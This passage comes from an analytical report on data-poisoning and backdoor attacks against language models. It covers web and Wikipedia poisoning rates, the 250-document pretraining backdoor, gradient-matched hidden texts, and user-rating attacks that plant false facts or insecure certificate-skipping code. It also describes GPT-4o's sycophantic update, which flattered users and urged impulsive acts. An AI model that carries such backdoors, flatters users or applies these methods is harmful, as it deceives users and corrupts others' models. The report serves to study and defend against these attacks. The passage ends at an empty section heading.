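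The second concerns Wikipedia. Its volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but model developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which permanently keep whatever each page contained when it was copied. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time an edit just before it. The researchers made no edits, but they estimated from records of past snapshots and reversions that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores bans and limits on editing.

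How much that matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues calculated that 6.5% of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model. In Dolma 3, the corpus for a later OLMo, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, so 6.5% of Wikipedia would be about 0.004% of the total. The two figures may use different units, but Wikipedia is clearly a small target in a corpus of mostly ordinary web pages.

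Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at the ordinary pages. Many of them have comment sections, where a stranger can add text to someone else's site. The researchers broke the chance that a planted comment reaches a training corpus into three steps:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

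They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced real comments with their own text and ran the result through the tools used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The filters for spam-like features, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of the scanned pages.

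The filters rejected most of the pages, but they weren't detecting the poison, since pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%). The estimate is also limited because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, many of which block automated comments, and tested only one openly published pipeline. Commercial developers may collect and filter data differently.

Deliberately defective text has also entered a real pretraining corpus. Some website owners use the tool Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched part of FineWeb, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, and found one of these maze pages among more than 443 million documents. That was about as many as the researchers expected, since their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters kept 3.0% of the maze pages that Common Crawl had archived. One page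 is harmless, but it got through filters meant to remove low-quality text.

All these estimates concern images or web text. Code from public repositories goes through different filters, which none of these studies tested.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) aimed to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Zhang and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given number of poisoned documents was always the same share. Souly and colleagues instead gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter,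 a standard estimate of the most efficient amount, so the larger models saw much more clean text.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. For the two smaller model sizes, they also tried half and twice the usual amount of clean data. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. An attacker could use this to make a model useless on certain documents, but the researchers chose this payload mainly because they could measure its effect during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They measured perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a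 rise of 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. The amount of clean data made little difference, and models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

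250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (20 per parameter), and 420,000 tokens are 0.00016% of that. The table gives this percentage for each model size, along with the number of poisoned documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the corpus.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
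| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If the share had decided the outcome, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400.

A second set of experiments used another payload, a switch from English to German. To save money, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into a single training step, the model needed more of them in total.

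Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger came after them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples required. Using a formula fitted to these results, they estimated that a dataset 100 times larger needs only three or four more poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is at most 0.09% of the largest dataset.

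The number needed does depend on how the developer trains the model. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, raised the number from 20 to 90. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload and one training recipe. The more general finding is that adding clean data barely changes the number needed.

### Why the count might stay constant

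Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which would offset the extra clean data. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues provide some support in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples each, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. The amount of data was fixed, so any trend came from the models. Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from two of the poisoned datasets, one containing harmful answers and the other politically biased ones.

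The third dataset is the most relevant to code models because it taught models to write insecure code, triggered by the year. Larger models again tended to learn more of the bad behaviour, but chance could plausibly explain this trend (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In one model family, Gemma 2, larger versions generally learned less of it. The trend for code becomes statistically significant without Gemma 2, but excluding a family because it doesn't fit is a weak way to establish a trend.

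Model size can't be the whole explanation. Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed, and the number of poisoned examples still determined whether the attack worked. They suspect the deciding factor is the number of separate training steps that include poison, which would explain why packing the examples into fewer steps made the attack less efficient.

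The rarity of the trigger probably matters too. The triggers in these experiments were odd strings that hardly ever occur in normal text, so clean documents contain almost no examples of the trigger followed by something harmless. Adding more clean documents therefore does little to weaken the link between trigger and payload.

For code, this suggests that the number of poisoned files needed depends on the trigger. In the certificate experiment, a common import line made a poor trigger because some 700 clean files probably contained it too. A corpus ten times larger would contain roughly 7,000 such files against the same 140 poisoned ones. With a common trigger, success probably depends on the poison's share of the files containing that trigger, so a larger corpus would still offer protection. A company's copyright notice or the name of a private module hardly appears outside that company's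 own files, however large the corpus grows. The number needed therefore seems most likely to stay constant when a selective vulnerability is aimed at one company. None of the studies described here tested this directly.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Fine-tuning and preference tuning could erase the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through those stages, but a year earlier Zhang and colleagues had put their own models, of 600 million to 7 billion parameters, through both. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data with imitation chat transcripts, then trained the models on clean data with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

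Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger. Another made the model repeat its private instructions. A third, which needed no trigger, made the model favour one product over another or state a false fact. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed.

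The gibberish attack also survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens out of 100 billion. That is the same order of magnitude as the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues used. The two studies make it likely that a few hundred documents could plant a gibberish backdoor that lasts into a finished chatbot, though neither demonstrated the whole process.

Souly and colleagues tested whether the language-switch backdoor survives further training. As a stand-in for safety training, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the attack success rate almost to zero in Pythia. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 of these examples brought the rate below 30%. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

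These results fit the earlier explanation for *Sleeper Agents*, that training mainly changes a model where it gets the examples wrong. A pretrained model will often comply with harmful requests even without a trigger, so safety training has a lot to correct and may also remove the triggered compliance. Similarly, a model would normally answer a German question in German, so training it to use English pushes it strongly away from the payload. Normal training data contains nothing like gibberish after a rare trigger, so training doesn't correct it. Training may or may not remove insecure code, depending on whether the model also writes the flaw without the trigger.

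Graf and colleagues found a weaker effect with less conspicuous text. They planted short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the pretraining data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Supervised fine-tuning shrank this gap from 19 percentage points to less than three. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept a gap of about seven points, so the larger model lost more of the effect. By contrast, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that larger models were more vulnerable to a payload that runs commands, even after clean post-training.

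### Planting behaviour that is absent from the data

In all these attacks, the poisoned documents contain the trigger, the payload or both, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for them. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) removes both from the documents. Its aim is defensive, to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner picks a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and publishes neither.

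The method relies on how training works. Each example pushes the model's weights in some direction, and two quite different texts can push them in nearly the same one. The researchers took a model they had trained themselves and calculated the direction in which the secret pair would push it. They then searched for other texts that pushed as closely as possible in that direction, and scattered those through the training data. In symbols, they looked for a text *x* that maximises

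cos(*g*(secret), *g*(*x*))

where *g* is the gradient, the direction of the push, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide.

The planted texts made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. After training, a model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked the secret response among its most likely continuations so often that the probability of this happening by chance was less than 1 in 10⁵⁵. The effect was stronger in larger models, and texts made with one size of model also worked on models of other sizes.

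As a backdoor, this is much weaker than those odds suggest. The test checks whether each token of the response is among the model's top 20 or so guesses, which is enough to identify a dataset but doesn't mean the model would write the whole response. The attacker also needs to know the victim's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, and to train a similar model first. The planted texts are jumbles of words, and a standard quality filter rejected every one. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives later training. *TrojanPuzzle* hid only one piece of its payload, but it used readable files and planted working code. *Winter Soldier* does show that searching a corpus for a known trigger or payload can't rule out poisoning, even in principle.

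### The objection that real pipelines are out of reach

Sceptics argue that experiments like these have little bearing on commercial models because companies keep their pipelines secret, filter the data they collect and choose their own post-training data. In their view, an outsider can neither reach the data nor predict what will happen to it.

The Nepenthes page shows that outside text reaches web corpora. Keeping the training recipe secret also protects less than it might seem to. Souly and colleagues placed their poisoned documents at random, and Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know the model's design, its tokeniser or the chat format it would later use. A large corpus also offers less protection than people once expected, at least against rare triggers and at sizes up to 260 billion tokens.

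Filtering is a stronger defence, but it works much better on some payloads than on others. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 comments into a corpus. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need to post about 6,300 comments, assuming that every site accepted them. Automated posting could handle either number, which is why Graf and colleagues consider the attack feasible.

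But 250 comments are not equivalent to 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words and sat in pages of unrelated text, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Gibberish is also easy to remove. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the web text, as Qwen's developers do before training, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Insecure code that runs is probably more like a false claim than like gibberish, because it doesn't look broken. A company can still scan code for known flaws, but poison can get past these scans, as the attacks of 2022 to 2024 showed.

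The objection is most convincing for post-training data. Zhang et al. and Hu et al. both accept that companies usually curate this data and keep it private. The finding that 50 to 90 examples are enough in fine-tuning is therefore more relevant to a team that downloads a public dataset than to a large developer. Souly et al. point out that developers also buy data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied this route less.

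It is still unknown whether the attack would work at larger scale or with more complex payloads. Developers now train on trillions of tokens. In a corpus of 10 trillion, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be spread nearly 40 times more thinly than in the largest experiment. The trend up to 13 billion parameters gives no sign that the attack would stop working, but it still might. More importantly, the pretraining experiments of Souly, Zhang and Graf tested gibberish, a change of language, leaked instructions, harmful answers and biased opinions, but not insecure code. A model has to learn much more to write a working program with a particular flaw than to produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues ask whether more complex behaviour needs more data. The figure of 250 is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the corpus, but it isn't an estimate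 of how many files it would take to plant a selective vulnerability.

There is little evidence of real attacks. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by searching two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. The search covered only this attack and data up to 2022, so it would have missed an edited Wikipedia page or a poisoned repository. The Nepenthes page confirms that defective text entered a corpus, but not that a model learned anything from it. In July 2026, Semgrep said it knew of no deliberately poisoned model in wide use, but poisoning could have gone unnoticed because a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions would be very hard to find.

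## 2025: changing a model through ordinary user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

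User ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post estimates how much the ratings contributed.

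*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any training on thumbs-up data risky. Lowe thought this was the first time the company had added a reward based on such data, but OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is part of how it normally shapes its models.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI used the same kind of signal to train the model and to approve it.

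The episode is good evidence that ordinary users' ratings can help change a deployed model in ways its developer doesn't want. It doesn't show that a few people could choose a specific change and get it into the model, because there was no known attacker, and the change was broad and unintentionally encouraged by many honest users.

### Why ratings seemed safe

Hilel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, took up that question in *LLM Hypnosis*, which first appeared in July 2025. They give three reasons why people had considered user ratings safe to train on. Companies combine ratings from many users, which should dilute any one user's influence. Preference tuning also seemed to have shallow effects, since earlier studies had found that it changed a model's tone, style and safety behaviour but not its factual knowledge. Finally, users can only rate the model's answers, not write their own.

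Rando and Tramèr's results had given some support to the last reason. Their malicious rater needed a lot of poisoned data, probably because the chatbot rarely wrote the harmful answers that the reward model had learned to favour.

Hilel and colleagues' attack gets around this by having the user ask for the payload. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and one that contains the payload. The attacker gives the payload a thumbs-up if it appears, and can give the ordinary answer a thumbs-down if that appears instead. The company then records a prompt, an answer from its own model, and a rating, as it would for any other user.

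Training on these records makes the model more likely to produce the payload when given the attacker's prompt again. This harms other people only if the change carries over to their prompts, which are ordinary questions that don't mention the payload. The attacker's prompt should therefore resemble the questions that victims are likely to ask.

### What one rating does

Most of the experiments used *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation* (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based on a psychological theory of how people judge gains and losses. DPO needs a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, but KTO needs only a single answer labelled good or bad. It therefore suits thumbs-up data, which is cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO.

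Both methods measure how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [ π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer to that prompt, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for a fixed copy of the model from before training. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. In the form that Hilel and colleagues used, the KTO loss is

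KTO loss = average of 1 − σ( *f* · β · [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*(*x*)] )

The average runs over all the rated answers, and the other symbols mean the following:

- *f* is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down.
- *z*(*x*) is the average of *r* over all the answers the model might give to *x*, and so measures how far the model has drifted on that prompt. Its technical name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
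- β, here 0.1, again sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.
- σ is the same function as in the reward-model formula.

After a thumbs-up, training reduces the loss by raising *r* above *z*, which makes the answer more likely. After a thumbs-down, it does the opposite. The original method lets the developer weight good and bad ratings differently, but this version weights them equally.

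The DPO loss, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the same *r*, β and σ:

DPO loss = average of −log σ( β · [*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)] )

Here the average is over pairs of answers to the same prompt, where *y*₁ is the answer the rater preferred and *y*₂ is the other. Training increases the difference between their values of *r*.

### Why an even choice works best

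Hilel and colleagues argue that the attack gives the strongest signal when the model is about equally likely to give either answer. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the attacker's prompt allows only two answers, and the model gives the payload with probability *p* and the ordinary answer with probability 1 − *p*. Training acts on the log-odds of the payload, *s* = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. At the start, the model is identical to its fixed copy, so *r* and *z* are both zero. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4. Treating *z* as fixed during the step, there are two cases:

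- The payload appears, with probability *p*, and gets a thumbs-up. Since log *p* rises at a rate of 1 − *p* as *s* rises, the rating pushes *s* upwards with a strength of (β/4)(1 − *p*).
- The ordinary answer appears, with probability 1 − *p*, and gets a thumbs-down. Since log(1 − *p*) falls at a rate of *p* as *s* rises, the rating also pushes *s* upwards, with a strength of (β/4)*p*.

Weighting each push by how often it happens gives

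average push = *p* · (β/4)(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*) · (β/4)*p* = (β/2) · *p*(1 − *p*)

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 50%. It is 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01, or 4% of the maximum, at 1%. The attacker has nothing to reward if the model never writes the payload, and a thumbs-up can't make the payload more likely if the model always writes it.

This is the average push per attempt. The push from a single thumbs-up is proportional to 1 − *p*, so it is strongest when the payload is rare. But at 1%, the attacker would need about 100 attempts to get one payload to reward. A 50% chance of the payload therefore saves the attacker time, though a limit on ratings per user would favour rarer payloads.

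DPO gives the same result. Two answers from the model to the prompt differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and each differing pair pushes *s* upwards with a strength of β/2. The average push from two answers is therefore β*p*(1 − *p*), the same as KTO gives for two. The first training step does not explain why the attack was weaker under DPO in practice.

An attacker can easily get close to an even choice. In a 2026 workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that the attack prompt got OpenAI's GPT-5 to produce the payload 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. Even 68% gives 87% of the maximum push under the formula. The GPT-5 result shows that a commercial model can be prompted to write the payload, but the researchers had no way to put the resulting ratings into OpenAI's training data.

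### Facts that the model did not know

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Hilel and colleagues made up two animals and tried to teach the model that the animals existed, to test whether preference tuning has only shallow effects. Each training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users' ratings.

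The researchers then gave the model questions with two possible answers, one that described the invented animal as real and one that a clean model might give. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model assigned the false answer the higher probability. The table shows the results for three versions of the attack.

| Training data | Share of questions on which the model favoured the false answer |
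|---|---|
| Before training | 5% |
| Attacker writes the answers and rates them | 97% |
| Attacker only prompts and rates | 51% |
| The same, with a likely victim's question added to the prompt | 65% |

The 97% result is strong evidence that preference tuning can add facts, at least when the attacker controls the answers. An ordinary user had a weaker effect. A model with no preference between the two answers would score about 50%, so the simplest version of the attack moved the model from clearly preferring the ordinary answer to having roughly no preference. Adding the victim's question made the attack more effective, as expected if the change carries over better between similar prompts.

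The model's general ability hardly changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of academic knowledge, it scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the attack in which the attacker wrote the answers. It scored around 60% after the other two attacks.

Choosing a false answer from two options is much easier for a model than producing it unprompted. In the 2026 revision, the researchers also asked open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the responses for outright repetition of the false claims and for subtler signs of their influence. According to the poster by Hilel and colleagues, the attack succeeded on these questions only 11% of the time for the invented animals, even with a large amount of training data, and 8% of the time for false financial news. For facts, then, an ordinary user can make a model more likely to choose a falsehood when it is offered as an option, but usually can't make the model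 produce it in an open-ended answer.

### Insecure code

The attack worked better on code. As in the certificate experiment, the attacker wanted the model to write web requests that don't check the server's certificate, this time in programs that contact a cryptocurrency exchange. The attacker gave a thumbs-up to insecure programs and a thumbs-down to secure ones. After training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model favoured the insecure version on 53% of two-choice questions, compared with 0% to 3% before. When the researchers used ordinary prompts to ask for code, 60% of the model's answers contained the flaw.

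Code and facts probably differed partly because the attack has to change so little in code. The model can already write a web request, and the attack changes only one setting in it. To state a false fact, the model has to reproduce a whole claim that appeared only in the attacker's examples. The code examples also looked more like normal answers, because the attacker's prompt specified only the insecure setting and left the model to write the rest of the program. The prompts about facts contained the complete sentence for the model to repeat.

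The number of poisoned ratings may also explain part of it. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred are enough to shift the model's behaviour, but 40% of 5,000 examples is 2,000 ratings. At one a minute, one person would need about 33 hours to submit them. A determined attacker could do that, but a company with many users would have far more than 3,000 honest ratings to mix with them.

The researchers also chose training settings that suited the test, which a real attacker could not do. For the open-ended questions, they used a lower learning rate and three passes through the data instead of one, because the model could otherwise collapse under KTO.

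### Dilution by honest ratings

The experiments with false financial news tested dilution directly. The payloads were four invented headlines, including one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 0 to 1,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 0 to 10,000, and trained 240 models for each combination. The table shows how often the models favoured the false headline on two-choice questions.

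| Ordinary examples | No poison | 1,000 poisoned examples | Poison rate with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9% |

Even models trained without poisoned data often chose the false headline. The researchers attribute this to the base model, which is small and tends to generate false information. Poisoning raised the rate above that baseline by 58 percentage points with 2,000 ordinary examples and by 41 points with 10,000. Five times as much ordinary data therefore removed a little under a third of the effect. This is more protection than in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, where adding clean data made almost no difference, but it is not nearly enough to prevent the attack.

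The test probably understates how much real users would help counter the attack. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from the ordinary examples, which were also unrelated to the headlines. In a coding product, many other users would ask for web requests and might give a thumbs-up to code that checks certificates, directly opposing the attacker's ratings.

A mathematical result from 2026 supports the idea that only relevant ratings help. In their analysis of flipped labels in DPO, Yang and colleagues simplified the model to a fixed list of features for each answer, with one adjustable weight per feature. In that setting, the number of flips needed to produce a particular model exactly is at least

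‖*g*‖ / (2β)

where *g* is the total pull that the honest comparisons would exert on the attacker's desired model, ‖*g*‖ is the size of that pull, and β has the same role as above. The bound holds because a single flip can counteract a pull of at most 2β. Honest comparisons add to the pull only if they concern features that the attacker wants to change. A million comparisons about poetry would therefore do nothing to protect the certificate check, whereas a few thousand about web requests might do a lot.

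Yang and colleagues also developed two algorithms for choosing which labels to flip. In one test, they took 50 comparisons from a public dataset, flipped seven, and trained a target model on the result. Both algorithms identified exactly those seven flips. In a related check, the model trained on the chosen flips was about 19 times closer to the target than to a model trained on the honest labels. The target was made by flipping labels, so a solution was certain to exist. The attacker also needed to know the features of every answer and be able to change other people's labels, neither of which an ordinary user can do. For a product that collects ratings, the more useful results are the conditions under which a given number of flips cannot produce a given model, since a developer could in principle use them to show that a small attack must fail.

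### Weaker results with DPO

In their revision, Hilel and colleagues repeated the basic attack with DPO, using the same model, data and proportions of poison. The success rates were only 11% and 5%. These low figures only weakly support the claim, in the abstract on the conference listing, that the effects persist under both KTO and DPO and that the weakness is therefore not specific to one loss.

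Other research has found similarly weak effects with DPO, even when the attacker writes the answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, the attack aimed to make models give unprompted negative opinions of AI. It succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both had learned the planted preference. The paper suggests that this is because DPO rewards the gap between two answers rather than the probability of the preferred one.

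That would also explain why the calculation for two answers doesn't predict the difference. When only two answers are possible, making one less likely must make the other more likely. A real model has many more possible answers, so DPO can widen the gap between the two rated answers by making the rejected one much less likely, and the probability it loses can go to a third answer instead of the payload. KTO responds to a thumbs-up by trying to make that answer more likely. However, Fu and colleagues achieved large effects with DPO on some models, so a company can't rely on DPO for protection.

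### How much carries over to a real product

Hilel and colleagues did not test a live product. They assembled the training data themselves, and a program assigned the ratings. They acknowledge that they studied only a few facts and headlines, one coding flaw and mainly one small model. No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026.

How a company uses ratings could matter more than any of these limits. The experiments trained the language model directly on individual ratings, whereas OpenAI describes using ratings as one of several reward signals during reinforcement learning. Even if a reward model learned from the attacker's ratings to favour code that skips certificate checks, the attacker would face the same obstacle as Rando and Tramèr's rater, because the language model rarely or never wrote such code on normal prompts. The attacker would have a better chance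 if the company also reused its customers' prompts for reinforcement learning, since the attacker's own prompt makes the model write the payload about half the time.

The prompts are also conspicuous. Ordinary users seldom ask a model to pick at random between two alternatives, one of them false or insecure, and then rate its choice, let alone hundreds of times. A company that looked for such prompts could probably block the attack in the form the researchers tested. Hilel and colleagues accept that companies may already have filters that would stop it, and say they contacted the major providers about the weakness. But most providers don't publish how they select ratings for training, so outsiders can't tell which, if any, are exposed.

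## 2025–2026: coding products that train on their users' behaviour

Some companies now train on whether developers keep, change or ignore a coding tool's suggestions. Unlike rating an answer, this takes no extra click. Cursor has explained its method in more detail than OpenAI has its use of thumbs-up ratings, so it is easier to work out what an attacker could influence in Cursor's training.

### What GitHub and Cursor collect

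On April 24, 2026, GitHub began training on the interactions of people who use Copilot on its individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+), unless they opt out. GitHub says it may use prompts, the code around the cursor, suggestions the user accepted or modified, comments and documentation, file names, repository structure, and ratings. It doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But if someone uses Copilot in a private repository, the code that Copilot reads counts as interaction data.

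GitHub does not train on interactions from users on its business plans. It had already spent about a year training on interactions from Microsoft employees, and reports that this raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. Those employees were a known group who could lose their jobs for poisoning the data, whereas anyone can open a free account.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* says that the company filters out sensitive data and removes identifying details where possible. These measures protect users' privacy, but if GitHub strips account names before training, investigators will find it harder to discover that hundreds of odd interactions came from one person.

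Cursor may train on codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets when a setting called Privacy Mode is off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. It doesn't train on the customer's data when the setting is on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that teams have Privacy Mode on by default and that their administrators can enforce it.

Policies at other companies vary. A news summary accompanying Feedbagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy* gives a secondhand account of an opt-out policy at Anthropic that covers chats and coding sessions. Zed, which makes a competing code editor, trains on customers' data only if they opt in.

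SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and merged the two companies' product and model teams, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). On November 30 it renamed the product Grok Build, the name of its own terminal tool, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The written policy changed only slightly around the time of the purchase. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, compared the June and July versions. The July version adds SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI unit, to the providers whose retention policies users should read. It also drops an exemption for older accounts and a statement about sharing prompts with model providers. In late November, Cursor still promised on its help page that Privacy Mode worked the same way for Grok 4.5, a model it built with SpaceXAI, as for any other model.

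Several incidents suggest that the companies' control over this data is looser than their policies imply:

- A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* admits that a snapshot of Cursor's own codebase entered the model's training data by accident.
- In July 2026, a security researcher found that the original Grok Build was uploading much more of users' repositories than its tasks required. SpaceXAI promised to delete the data, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). A company statement quoted by Willison (2026) says that the early beta retained data by default and that this default is now off.
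- The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an internal inquiry from the weeks before SpaceX launched a personal agent in August.
- Cursor turned on a new code-hosting service by default for paying customers without publishing data terms for it, as Constantin (2026), in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, reported.

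None of these incidents involved poisoning. But a company can't screen code for poison if it doesn't know that the code is in its training set.

### How a keystroke becomes a reward

Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit, was the first model Cursor trained on users' live reactions. It runs every time the user types or moves the cursor, and by September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses the Tab key.

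Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the average reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to suggest nothing when a suggestion is less likely than that to succeed. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the file.

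Cursor then adjusts the weights with a *policy gradient*, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The direction of the adjustment is

average of *R*(*s*, *a*) · ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

where *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the suggestion, *R* is the reward, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely in similar code, and rejected ones become less likely.

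The formula is exact only if the current version of the model generated the suggestions, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to get usable data. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

The software project RLinf soon built an open version of this loop. Its *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified editor plugin that reports a suggestion as accepted when the user presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the user makes a different edit. RLinf had too few users to test the loop, so it used a language model to score suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. After training on about 3,000 Python samples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved its score from 4.5 to 6.9,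 passing a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5.

Some of that gain may reflect the scorer's biases, because a language model also graded the test. Even so, a small amount of feedback shifted the model substantially towards whatever the scorer rewarded, which is the effect an attacker who supplies feedback wants.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

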